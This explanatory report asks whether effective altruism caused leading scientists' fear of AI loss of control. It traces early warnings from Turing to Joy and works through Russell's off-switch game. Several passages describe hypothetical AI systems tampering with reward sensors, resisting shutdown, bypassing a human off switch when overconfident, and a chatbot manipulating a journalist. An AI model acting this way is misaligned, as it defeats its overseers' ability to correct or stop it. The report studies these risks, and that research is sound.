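# AI scientists who came to fear catastrophic AI risk outside effective altruism, and why fewer such voices come from Chinese companies

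## What is being asked, and what counts as a tie to effective altruism

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are computer scientists who have spent their careers on artificial intelligence and now warn that people could lose control of it. Hinton, of the University of Toronto, and Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, helped to develop deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies almost all current AI. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and later that month all three signed a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI risks for governments, and Hinton and Russell were among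 its senior advisers.

The two non-profits behind the best-known open letters of 2023 had both taken money from a funder close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Some observers conclude that the movement manufactured the alarm. Others answer that the scientists would have become alarmed anyway. Settling this requires working out what would have happened in the West if effective altruism had never existed, which is difficult. China is relevant because comparable warnings seem rarer from people inside Chinese AI companies, and the movement's weaker presence there is one possible reason among several.

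### Effective altruism and its interest in AI

Effective altruism (EA) took shape between about 2009 and 2012, largely in Oxford. The philosopher Toby Ord set up Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charities that achieve a lot per pound, and 64 people joined in its first year. In February 2011 William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, and Benjamin Todd launched 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. That December a small group voted to call the charity that would house both projects the "Centre for Effective Altruism". They did not expect the public to hear much of it. In the United States GiveWell, founded in 2007 by two former hedge-fund employees, took a similar approach to ranking charities. Early favourites included malaria nets and deworming pills, where a donor can estimate what each dollar does.

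*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces effective altruism's concern with AI risk to a separate source, two institutes older than the movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. MIRI changed course around 2005 because its staff had come to think that superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every mental task, might wipe people out. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied all kinds of threats to human survival. People at both institutes thought it likely that AI progress would eventually accelerate sharply. The usual reason given is recursive self-improvement, in which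 AI systems improve AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the next.

MIRI's readers and the Oxford altruists soon mixed. In June 2012 MacAskill wrote on an online forum that new effective altruists tended to start with global poverty or animal suffering and then often accepted the arguments for reducing risks to humanity's survival. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* reprints the remark as evidence of a hidden agenda. Whether or not that charge is fair, the remark shows that people in the movement were worried about extinction around the time it got its name, before it made any large grants for AI.

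Effective altruists reasoned roughly that if future people count as much as present ones, and there could be enormously many of them, then even a small cut in the chance of extinction may be worth more than anything else a donor can buy. They call the view behind this longtermism. The people with the most money took longer to persuade. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) recounts that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, declined in 2011 to recommend a grant to MIRI, and that the funder he went on to lead revised its view of AI safety in 2015. In 2016 Karnofsky made the case for AI safety in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using three tests: how much is at stake (importance), how little others spend on the problem (neglectedness) and how far money can help (tractability). He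 gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution would arrive within twenty years. He also noted that most groups working on the risk had connections to effective altruism, and that few of their staff had much experience of mainstream AI research.

Karnofsky's funder, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). By 2023 it had put about $330 million into AI risk, according to Campos and Schiff. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, for technical safety, security and the training of new people, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The *AI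 safety funder bulletin* lists about $60 million in 2025 from the next-largest source, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, and about $10 million from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, which is outside the movement. Other outside money is arriving (the OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million in 2026), but for most of the past decade anyone who wanted a grant to study AI catastrophe would probably have applied to people in or near EA.

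### What the scientists fear

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier-risk concern is the belief that these models or their successors could cause a catastrophe, including through loss of control. Many people worry about AI for other reasons. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), an investigation for the Canadian news site The Logic, describes Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico who signed the March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems. He signed because of job losses and companies taking people's data without consent. Two months later he declined to sign the 22-word statement on extinction, because he found the idea of AI wiping out humanity anthropomorphic and poorly founded in science. Someone who signs that statement in earnest has frontier-risk concern, but Brena does not, so a signature on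 the pause letter is not enough to establish it.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Campos and Schiff recall a chatbot that tried, in early 2023, to persuade a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. The chatbot was misaligned, since nobody at the company had wanted that, but the company's engineers still had full control of it because they could restrict it or switch it off.

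Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Karnofsky's example starts from a program that learned to play Atari games by maximising its score. If a far more capable system learned in the same way and could act in the wider world, its surest way to get a high score might be to tamper with the sensor that reports the score, and then to keep people from switching it off for as long as possible. This would literally satisfy its training objective. In this example misalignment leads to loss of control, and the two terms often appear together because of this link.

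Official definitions of loss of control differ in how much they require. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of them. In the European Union's code of practice, it means people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the International AI Safety Report also requires that there be no clear way to regain control. A system that escaped its operators for a weekend would meet the European definition but perhaps not the other. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) broadens the concept further, arguing that humanity could lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gained it.

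### Four grades of tie

A person can be tied to effective altruism in at least four ways, ranging from strong to weak, and nearly every prominent AI researcher has the weakest kind of tie.

Membership is the strongest tie. Members call themselves effective altruists, have taken the giving pledge, or work for one of the movement's own organisations. Bengio told Brownell that he does not identify as an effective altruist. Such denials can be hard to judge because the label has become unwelcome in places. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run the AI company Anthropic, have distanced themselves from the movement, though they remain publicly entangled with it. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's own forum, complains that people have gone from not mentioning EA to disparaging it. Still,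 the surveys that Taillandier and colleagues cite found that members were mostly between 25 and 34 years old, and a denial is more credible from a scientist who was famous before the movement had a name than from a thirty-year-old whose first grant came from it.

The next kind of tie is funding, such as the money Russell's research centre at Berkeley has received from Coefficient Giving. A grant that arrives after someone has published their worry cannot have caused it, though it may explain why so many people later heard of it.

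Personal contact covers shared boards, conferences and invitations to sign things. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, invited Brena to sign the extinction statement under the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Whether this invitation counts as a tie to effective altruism is arguable, because the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, told Brownell that the institute has no affiliation with the movement and had taken no money from Coefficient Giving since 2020.

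The weakest tie is exposure to the movement's arguments through a book, a talk or a colleague. Such exposure does not reliably persuade people. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), read Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark and told Brownell, "I look for it, and I do not see an argument." The arguments are also hard to credit to effective altruism alone, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about AI risk before the movement existed. Their early work would exist without it, though probably with fewer readers.

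The number of these scientists who were independent of EA depends heavily on what counts as a tie. Most were independent if only membership counts, but if exposure counts too, hardly anyone in AI was independent by 2023.

### Three claims about a world without the movement

Campos and Schiff explain counterfactual impact with a grant to an imaginary researcher, Alice. The grant's effect is how much further her line of research got than it would have if she had not pursued it. If ten other teams were after the same result, that difference may be small. Real cases are harder to judge. Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI $30 million, and some people in AI safety think the money sped up dangerous progress. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised it elsewhere. The question in this report concerns a whole movement rather than a single grant.

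The question is easier to answer in parts. The first part is the claim that some leading scientists would still have become concerned about catastrophic AI risk without EA. The evidence for this is biographical: writings that predate the movement, a datable change of mind, or reasoning that starts from the scientist's own research. Because the claim is only about "some" scientists, a couple of well-documented cases would support it strongly.

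They would do little to support the claim that a research field would still have formed, with paid posts, students, conferences and a shared list of problems. A field needs money and recruits, and the movement supplied much of both. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it "jumpstarted" AI safety from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. But Karnofsky reported in 2016 that many strong academics had applied for an earlier round of safety grants from the Future of Life Institute, funded mostly by Elon Musk. Some researchers were evidently willing to do the work if it was funded, whether or not the funder was an effective altruist.

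A separate claim is that AI developers would still have set up safety work. Both founders' beliefs and ordinary commercial motives matter here, since a company would struggle to sell an assistant that ignores its instructions. MIRI was also as much a part of the early history as EA was. Campos and Schiff describe how Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, which was started in 2010 and is now Google's AI laboratory, to Peter Thiel, who became its first investor.

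Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Hinton might have worried about AI even if there had been no field of AI safety. Companies might have built safety teams to protect their products without any famous scientist warning of extinction.

Each claim also involves an unstated date. Suppose that without EA the research field would still have formed, but only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Then EA gave the field a head start of about seven years rather than creating it. How much that matters depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive. Seven years might be most of the time available if they are close, but a field that started late could catch up if they are decades away.

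### Two accounts of where the concern came from

Critics describe the concern as the product of a funded movement. Brownell writes of a "coordinated and well-funded global effort" to persuade lawmakers and the public, run by people who share donors and a worldview. Sutton told her that the open letters were meant to shift the range of acceptable opinion. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, thought that abundant EA money had probably influenced which topics junior academics chose. Gebru (2022) had already argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that the movement's ideology was driving the AI research agenda. Another critic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, estimated that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI (Fortune, 2025).

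The scholarly version is more measured. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats ideas from effective altruism and longtermism as foundational to the field, and describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions keep its community going. That account can be true even if everyone involved is sincere.

Defenders say the scientists came to fear catastrophic AI risk on technical grounds, by looking at what the systems could do and how people train them. Bengio told Brownell that his work on the letters was essential to protect democracy and society from AI's threats, and that he had no affiliation with the organisations behind the two best-known letters. He did not directly answer her question about what influence the movement's ideas had had on him. Brownell leaves open whether Hinton and Bengio share Bostrom and Yudkowsky's worldview or only their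 worry.

In clear cases one can tell a technical route from an EA one. Taillandier and colleagues interviewed a graduate student who had resisted the movement's arguments about AI because they seemed to conflict with what he knew of machine learning. He changed his mind by an EA route, through population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with how to value people who do not yet exist. If the defenders are right, we would expect Hinton, Bengio and Russell to attribute their fear mainly to something they learned about machines.

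Those accounts depend on memory, which is selective. People recall the episode that makes a good story and forget the conversations that led up to it, and a scientist whom critics call a mouthpiece has a reason to stress independence. Early texts avoid these problems, but an essay from decades ago proves only that someone could have the idea, not that anyone later got it from there. Grant records list who paid whom and when, without explaining the recipient's beliefs. Surveys measure how far a concern has spread, but a researcher who ticks the box for extinction risk may have got the idea from an experiment or a podcast. China differs from the West in its exposure to effective altruism, but also in its politics, in what employees can safely say in public, and in the commercial position of its AI companies. With two cases and that many differences, nobody can attribute a gap in public warnings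 to one of them without further evidence.

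## Warnings written before effective altruism existed

### From Turing to Joy

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing, whose work underlies the theory of the digital computer, spoke on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he supposed that people would build machines able to learn. Such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Turing concluded that at some stage we would "have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He said little there about why able machines would end up in charge. He discussed the danger elsewhere that year, in a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). Turing thought that even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off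 the power at strategic moments, we would feel humbled as a species.

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He opened *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*, by disputing the belief that nothing comes out of a machine unless people have put it in, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a type of checkers program developed at IBM. It reviewed past games and changed the weight it gave to features of the board, such as the mobility of the pieces, to fit the games that had ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it was clearly better than its own programmer.

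People might eventually work out why such a machine did what it did and still be too late, like a driver who brakes after the car has hit the wall. Wiener also worried about the machine's goal. Commanders could not train a machine on real push-button wars, because fighting enough of them would probably kill everyone. They would have to use a war game with rules for scoring a victory. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points by sacrificing the nation's survival. Designers therefore had to be sure that the goal they gave a machine was the one they really wanted, and not "a colorful imitation of it". Wiener had described misalignment leading to loss of control in 1960. In his argument, a badly chosen goal and a machine too fast to interrupt are enough to create the danger, even if the machine is not conscious, hostile or more intelligent than people.

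Four months later Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". This does not really answer Wiener's point. The war-game machine has no will either and follows its instructions exactly, and the trouble comes from the subsidiary intentions, which the programmer never examined.

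I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, added an argument about how far and how fast machine ability might grow. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
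3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.
4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

This is the earliest well-known statement of what people now call recursive self-improvement. The argument depends mostly on its third step. A machine that can design a better one provides only a single improvement. An explosion requires each generation to find the next improvement quickly, even after the easy ones have been made. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen but did not argue for it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was closer on the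 design, which he guessed would be a very large artificial neural network that learned partly through positive and negative reinforcement and was good with language.

Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early. He put its value at a million times that of the economist Keynes, but cautioned that "the sign is uncertain", since people might become redundant. Five years later he emphasised precaution more. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, reprints the key passages. Good also explained why Turing's remedy, turning off the power, might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they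 were well paid, choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Nobody seems to have cited the 1970 paper for its discussion of superintelligence until 2012.

Thirty years after that proposal, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached a far larger audience with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in the magazine *Wired*. Joy writes that his unease began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but now someone he respected was making a strong case that they were possible. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, and the passage that troubled him most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who had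 killed three people with bombs. Kaczynski wrote that people would hand over decisions one by one because machines decided better, until they depended on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Joy then read the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior robots to squeeze people out through ordinary economic competition.

Joy's own contribution was to group robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He argued that all three could produce things that copy themselves, which a bomb cannot do, and that all three needed knowledge more than rare materials or large facilities. He expected new electronics to keep chips improving for another thirty years, making computers a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000. That might make an intelligent robot possible, and from there he thought it was "only a small step" to robots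 that made evolved copies of themselves. Joy wrote almost nothing about how anyone would create the software, so his argument about robots depends on the assumption that enough computing power would produce intelligence. His firmest evidence came from his own career trying to make software reliable, which made him doubt that a project of this size would go as planned.

Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, on the model of the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He also wanted outside verification and an oath for engineers like the one doctors take. Sid Karin, who directed an American supercomputing partnership, said the essay was "getting a lot of buzz" (Karin (2000)). Joy complained that many people who knew about the dangers stayed "strangely silent" or told him that experts had already written about them.

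A separate group around the Singularity Institute (founded in 2000, now MIRI) came to make similar arguments over the following decade, before its social circle merged with that of effective altruism.

### The 2008 to 2009 panel

The closest AI researchers came to a collective verdict was a panel on long-term AI futures at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, set it up in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to separate myths from "potential realities" in people's anxieties about AI, and to consider whether research needed guidelines. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the chairs. Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz are on the list, but not Hinton, Bengio or Russell.

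The panel talked for several months by email and phone and met at Asilomar, in California, at the end of February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes three subgroups. The first discussed the pace of AI and the fear of losing control. The second considered nearer-term problems, including privacy and malicious software that could learn about its victims. The third dealt with law and ethics, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

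The panel's members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, and turning attention back to problems that researchers could act on. They still saw value in more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, and some wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly and estimate its likelihood.

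Horvitz and Selman recommended that scientists share the rationale for their comfort, but the report contains very little of it. The closest it comes is a comparison with the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where molecular biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA. The biologists faced a sudden new ability to modify genes and had recently halted some of the research, whereas AI researchers openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a fair reason not to hurry, but it does not show that people would keep control of a highly capable system if one arrived. The chairs called the document an interim report, and a 2012 reprint keeps that title (Horvitz and Selman 2012, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*).

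The panel met as effective altruism was just taking shape, before the movement had any money for AI, so it gives a rough baseline for what leading AI researchers thought without the movement's influence. Most of them were not worried. Selman, the panel's co-chair, later recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that members saw "no high urgency for immediate action" and that the warnings came from outside AI. This is evidence against the idea that the movement simply took over an alarm already common in the field. Interest in the subject continued after the panel's report, and Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces that long-running study of AI's effects on society to the panel.

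### Why so little followed

People warned that machines could escape human control before effective altruism existed. Joy's essay, the latest of the four texts, appeared about nine years before the movement began to form. But the four warnings were not independent. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, Good had worked with Turing, and Joy got his worry from Kurzweil, Kaczynski and Moravec. Muehlhauser, whose timeline starts with an 1863 essay by Butler, likewise concludes that the ideas changed gradually as people passed them on, rather than springing from a few great minds. The texts therefore show that a scientist who went looking could find the danger described in print, but not how often a scientist would think of it alone.

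The idea was also discussed publicly. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers that the fear of man-made devices destroying their makers was as old as the human race. Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with *U.S. News & World Report*. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, found it unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes a passage in which he left open whether people could keep "some sort of control".

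Yet for fifty years hardly anyone did anything about it. There was no funder, no research post for work on control, and no company with a policy on it. The literature consists of a few scattered pieces. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), an article in the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association's newsletter, raised the question of control directly. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge complained that Good had described the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. The textbook that Russell co-wrote included the question "What if we do succeed?" in 1995. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, fairly describes these ideas as having "emerged at the margins of academic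 thought".

The natural reply, which has considerable merit, is that machines were too weak for anyone to act. The most worrying system Wiener could point to played checkers. The AAAI panel said its situation differed from the biologists' because AI progress was slow. Five years later, according to Selman's slides, many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. On this account, the scientists were waiting for evidence and responded when it came, without anyone having to organise them.

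The reply leaves some things unexplained, though. Samuel's objection to Wiener was one of principle and would apply to any machine, however weak or powerful. Some work was also possible with weak machines. A researcher in 1970 could have studied how a machine might get round its off switch, since Good did so with only a pen. The panel itself thought that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile with the systems of 2009. MIRI was working on the problem in the 2000s, and Coefficient Giving was paying for such work well before ChatGPT. Weak machines explain why most AI researchers saw no reason to change their plans, but not why so few of those who took the danger seriously managed to set anything up. The lack of money and of an organisation seems to explain that better.

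Other sciences suggest what might have happened next without the movement. The biologists of 1975 organised themselves almost as soon as the technology appeared. The physicists were slower. Joy notes that the Pugwash conferences on nuclear arms began in 1957, which he judged "roughly 15 years too late". AI researchers without effective altruism might have resembled either group. It is impossible to tell which from the historical record, because the two likely causes of their concern, progress in AI and the movement itself, arrived almost together. Selman dates the change of mood in the field to about 2014, when machine perception began to work. The movement's largest funder took up AI safety the following year.

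## Stuart Russell: from a textbook question to a research programme

Russell's concern began with a question that he and Peter Norvig asked at the end of their 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They asked what would happen if AI researchers achieved their aim. Russell had borrowed the question from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young scholar confuses a panel of literary theorists by asking what would follow if everyone agreed with them. Russell and Norvig mentioned good and bad outcomes but had no firm answer.

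Russell returned to the question in the early 2010s. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, he writes that by 2010 many people had begun to suspect that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, and that most of them were outside AI research. By 2013 he thought the question might be the most important one facing humanity. That year Human Rights Watch emailed him about a campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, and he became one of the campaign's best-known scientific supporters.

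The weapons campaign does not explain Russell's fear of losing control of AI, though. In a February 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, he said he would like to keep autonomous weapons "as a separate concern". He objects to them because they scale. A computer that can do something once, including killing, can do it a billion times for little extra money. Such weapons could be quite stupid and still kill huge numbers of people. The one connection he sees is that a far more capable AI system with no body might find it convenient to take over a fleet of them.

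In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, partly with money from Coefficient Giving. That year he and his colleagues also published the first papers on the remedy he still recommends. His book *Human Compatible* came out in 2019. Bengio read it, and it has a Chinese edition.

### Why a fixed objective is dangerous

Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he traces it to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. Later thinkers made this precise by defining a rational agent as one that gives every outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. AI researchers applied this definition to machines. People supply the objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. For example,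 a route planner gets a cost function to minimise, and a reinforcement learning system gets a reward to maximise.

The problem arises when someone has to write the objective down. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got his wish, and starved. Russell gave the Carnegie Council a more technical example. Engineers usually train an image classifier to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Google's classifier labelled a person as a gorilla, which was far worse than confusing two breeds of terrier. People use about 20,000 visual categories, and a system could mistake any one of them for any other. A complete objective would therefore need some 400 million numbers to specify how bad each error would be, and nobody has ever written them down.

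A faulty objective does more damage in a more capable machine, whereas ordinary engineering faults tend to shrink as a product improves. Russell says chess programs never try to bribe the referee because they are too stupid to think of it. Another example is an instruction to reach the airport as fast as possible, which leaves out every concern except speed. A weak system given this instruction picks a good road. A stronger one that drives the car might also run red lights, and one that controlled the city's traffic signals could hold everyone else at red, including ambulances.

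A machine with a fixed goal also has a reason to stop people from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, repeats his line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a robot that is indifferent to its own survival can't deliver the coffee after someone has turned it off, so staying on is part of the task. The paper rejects the view, which it attributes to Facebook's AI expert among others, that a machine would resist being switched off only if someone had programmed it to preserve itself.

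This is close to Wiener's argument of 1960. It depends on a machine's reach, meaning what it can act on, which Russell sometimes leaves in the background. A chess program whose only output is a move on the board cannot bribe anyone, however clever it is. Russell more or less grants this in *If We Succeed*, where he treats the standard model as a special case that works when people can fully specify what they want within the machine's scope of action. The danger therefore depends on what people connect a system to, as well as on how capable it is. This limited the argument when most AI systems were in laboratories, but it matters less now that companies give AI agents access to email, code and the open internet.

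### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines a fixed objective. *Human Compatible* sets out three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Behaviour here includes choices, commands, requests and even doing nothing.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, expresses this mathematically as a game between a human and a robot. The game has a set of possible states of the world, actions for each player, and probabilities for how the world changes after they act. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity, usually written θ, that stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for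 each possible θ and revises those probabilities as it watches what the human does. Researchers now call games of this kind assistance games.

The older technique of inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their behaviour, and it assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game the person knows the robot is there, and this changes how both should act. The person might slow down and exaggerate a movement to teach the robot, and the robot can allow for that. The two also share the person's reward, so a robot that watches someone make coffee should conclude that the person wants coffee, rather than come to want coffee itself.

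A decision-maker who is unsure whether an action is very good or very bad can normally act on its average value, as if there were no uncertainty. Russell, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, both point out that this shortcut fails when a machine can still learn more about the objective before it commits itself. A human who can switch the machine off is a source of that information.

### The off-switch game with numbers

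In the off-switch game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which scores zero; or defer, announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this with Nature as an extra player, who draws the action's value at random before the game begins. The human knows the result, but the robot knows only the odds.

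Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once, which is the average harm the switch prevents.

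If the human instead errs 10 per cent of the time in either direction, she allows the good action nine times in ten, which adds 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2. She also lets the bad one through one time in ten, which subtracts 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.4. Deferring is now worth 6.8, still well above 4.

| The robot's belief about the action | The human | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of +10, 20% chance of −20 | never errs | 4 | 0 | 8 |
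| 80% chance of +10, 20% chance of −20 | errs 10% of the time | 4 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 80% chance of +10, 20% chance of −20 | tosses a coin | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| certain of +10 | errs 10% of the time | 10 | 0 | 9 |

With these payoffs, each percentage point of human error lowers the value of deferring by 0.12, so the robot should defer as long as the human is wrong less than a third of the time. If the human presses the switch at random, the robot has no reason to defer, because her decision carries no information about the action.

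The last row is the worrying one. If the robot is sure the action is worth +10, a human who errs one time in ten can only lower the score, from 10 if the robot bypasses the switch to 9 if it defers to her. With these payoffs and this human, the robot does better by bypassing her even when it is less than certain, as long as it thinks the action is more than about 95 per cent likely to be good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general versions. If the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. If the robot is certain of the human's preferences, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. They also give a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the value of the action follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

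advantage of deferring = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here *r* is the average rate at which the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its true value, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The formula shows that the robot stays deferential when it has real doubt about the action and the human's choices track the action's value.

Designers cannot make the robot as uncertain as possible about what its customer wants, because it would then be useless. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that also received a noisy hint about the customer's wishes, it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less helpful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. A safer machine may therefore sell less well, which is a problem for the proposal because companies would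 have to adopt it voluntarily.

### Objections

Russell told the Carnegie Council that he had "not heard any pushback that holds together". That was too dismissive, even in 2020.

People are not rational, and a machine that assumes they are will misjudge what they want. Russell raises this himself in *If We Succeed*. The loser of a chess game made a move that led to a forced defeat, so a machine that took the player to be perfectly rational would infer that the player wanted to lose. He replies that the machine must model how people really think, including their limited computing power and their habit of pursuing small subtasks inside larger plans. This is reasonable, but the same lost game fits both a player who wanted to win and blundered and one who wanted to lose and played well, and behaviour alone cannot show which is true. Someone has to build in assumptions about how people err, and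 those assumptions can be as incomplete as any objective. The off-switch paper also considers an easy case, because its human errs mostly when little is at stake, while real people make serious mistakes about important things.

Preferences change, too. Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person as they are in 2022 or as they will be in 2035, and he worries that it might gradually shape people's wishes into ones that are easier to satisfy. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell also co-wrote, studies a robot that acts for many people at once. Results from voting theory suggest that people may then misrepresent what they want to sway the robot. The paper explores a partial solution, in which people have to demonstrate their preferences through choices that leave them worse off if they mislead. Russell counts all of these as open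 research problems.

Another difficulty is that a machine confident about its objective stops deferring to humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and argue that it is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. They advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. That is true, but an off switch exists mainly for cases where the designers got something wrong, and a machine that is wrongly confident is the one most likely to bypass it. They also note that in their model the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective. If there were others, the robot might disable the switch and gather the information itself before deciding. The guarantee holds for a machine that starts out suitably uncertain about the objective and cannot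 resolve that uncertainty without the human. Nobody knows how to make sure that a very capable machine stays that way, and this seems the most serious gap in the theory.

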